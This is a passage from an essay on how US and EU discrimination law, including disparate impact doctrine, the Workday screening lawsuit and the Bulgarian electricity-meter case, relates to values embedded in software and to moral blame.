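American law has two doctrines that might apply. "Disparate treatment" covers intentional discrimination, so it fits masking but not accidents. "Disparate impact" covers practices that fall more heavily on one group, whatever their purpose. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes how a disparate impact claim works under Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The worker identifies a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

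Barocas and Selbst doubted that this second doctrine would catch much biased software. Suppose a program predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. If women used to leave the company sooner because their managers treated them badly, the program may give women lower scores, and its predictions may be accurate. As with the hospital risk score, that accuracy would help to defend the bias, because the employer can argue that staff turnover is expensive and that the program predicts it correctly.

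Since December 2025 the federal government has moved sharply towards intent. It began with Title VI, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. As Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate impact liability* (2025) explains, the Department of Justice deleted the references to discriminatory "effect" from its Title VI regulations. The old wording restricted where recipients could put facilities if the location had the effect of excluding people, which is close to what Winner accused Moses of doing on purpose. Other departments followed with final rules, which a table in the National Law Review lists as effective in May 2026 for the Interior Department and published in June for the Transportation Department.

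A bus company that receives Transportation Department funding might use software to choose which stops to close, and the closures might mostly affect Black neighbourhoods. HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026) reports that, under a new rule, the department's regulations prohibit only intentional discrimination. The pattern of closures could still be evidence of intent, but weak evidence if low ticket sales explained it equally well.

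Employers can still be liable under Title VII for disparate impact, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. On 9 June 2026 the Department of Justice published an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unlawful, and that liability for effects alone is unconstitutional. Part of its reasoning, according to HR Law Watch, is that employers who fear such claims may feel pressure to take race into account. But Djuric (2026), in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional*, notes that the opinion isn't binding and can't shield employers from liability. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII, and an agency cannot repeal it, according to Ogletree Deakins. The EEOC has shifted its own enforcement towards intentional discrimination, so more of the enforcement against disparate impact now falls to private plaintiffs.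 Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains that state and local disparate-impact laws also remain.

One such plaintiff is Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, who sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had been rejected for every one of more than a hundred jobs he applied for through employers that used Workday's screening tools. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claim about the tools' effects continue. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the part of the case about age. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

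### Electricity meters in Bulgaria

European Union law addresses effects more directly. Under its Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice *would* put people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply similar tests to sex, age, disability and religion. The word "would" makes the test resemble Brey's idea of a tendency, because a claimant may be able to show what a practice is liable to do before anyone has counted the people it disadvantages.

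The leading case concerns the height of electricity meters. The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most places. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them at six or seven metres, where customers could not easily read them, and said this was to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. If it hadn't, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, unless it was necessary to prevent tampering. The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, but the meters put her at the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

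Courts thus look at the facts an intentionalist cares about when a rule concerns intent, and at the facts a causalist cares about when it concerns effects. But neither kind of rule is evidence about what an embedded value is, because legislators have to consider how easily people can prove a claim, how much compliance costs and what a constitution allows. A causalist might think it unfair to fine a small firm for an effect it couldn't have detected, and an intentionalist might favour fines for effects because intentions are so hard to prove. Nor does a change in the law by itself change the values a system embeds. The Transportation Department did not remove disvalues from bus software across the country just by publishing a rule.

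American and European law also both ask whether there was a less harmful way to achieve the same aim. Neither philosophical definition does.

### Embedding and blame

Legal liability is different from moral blame, and neither follows from the claim that a disvalue is embedded. On the causalist account, a system can have a disvalue that is nobody's fault. For example, when the old residency match first began to treat married couples unfairly, perhaps no one was to blame, since its designers could hardly have foreseen the problem. But whoever ran the match later and ignored the couples' complaints may be to blame.

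An intentionalist can blame people for a harm without finding that the system embodies a disvalue. Negligence, for example, requires only that someone failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. A person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. The clinic that used faulty random numbers to hand out a scarce drug could have tested its program for, say, $500. If there was a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would do $200,000 worth of harm, then *P* × *L* is $10,000, and skipping the test was negligent. Nothing in the calculation refers to what the clinic wanted.

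Someone can also be to blame when a system has no embedded disvalue on either account. A manager might order a filter that rejects older applicants, but a programming error leaves it switched off. The manager has still behaved badly, even though the program treats everyone alike.

| Case | Disvalue on the causalist account? | Disvalue on the intentionalist account? | Is anyone to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
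| United's penalty on rival flights | Yes | Yes | Yes, those who ordered it |
| Couples entering the old residency match | Yes, if the disadvantage was unfair | No | Perhaps nobody at first |
| The clinic's faulty random numbers | Yes | No | Yes, those who should have tested the program |
| The age filter that never ran | No | No | Yes, the manager |

People who had no part in the design may also be to blame. An employer that keeps using a recruitment program after reading an audit of its bias shares responsibility for the next unfair rejection, even if a vendor wrote all the code. In Mobley's case, the judge reasoned that the vendor could also be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to its software the decision of whom to reject.
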